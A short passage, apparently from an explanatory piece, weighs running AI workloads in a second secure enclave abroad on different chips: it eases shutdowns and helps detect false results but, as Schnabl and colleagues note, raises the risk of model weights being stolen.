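A second enclave in another country, with a different manufacturer's chips, would make a shutdown less damaging. It would also make a false result harder to pass off, because the two enclaves' results should agree. But the developer would have to trust both sites with its weights, and Schnabl and colleagues point out that each extra system makes secrets less safe, since a thief has to break into only one of them.
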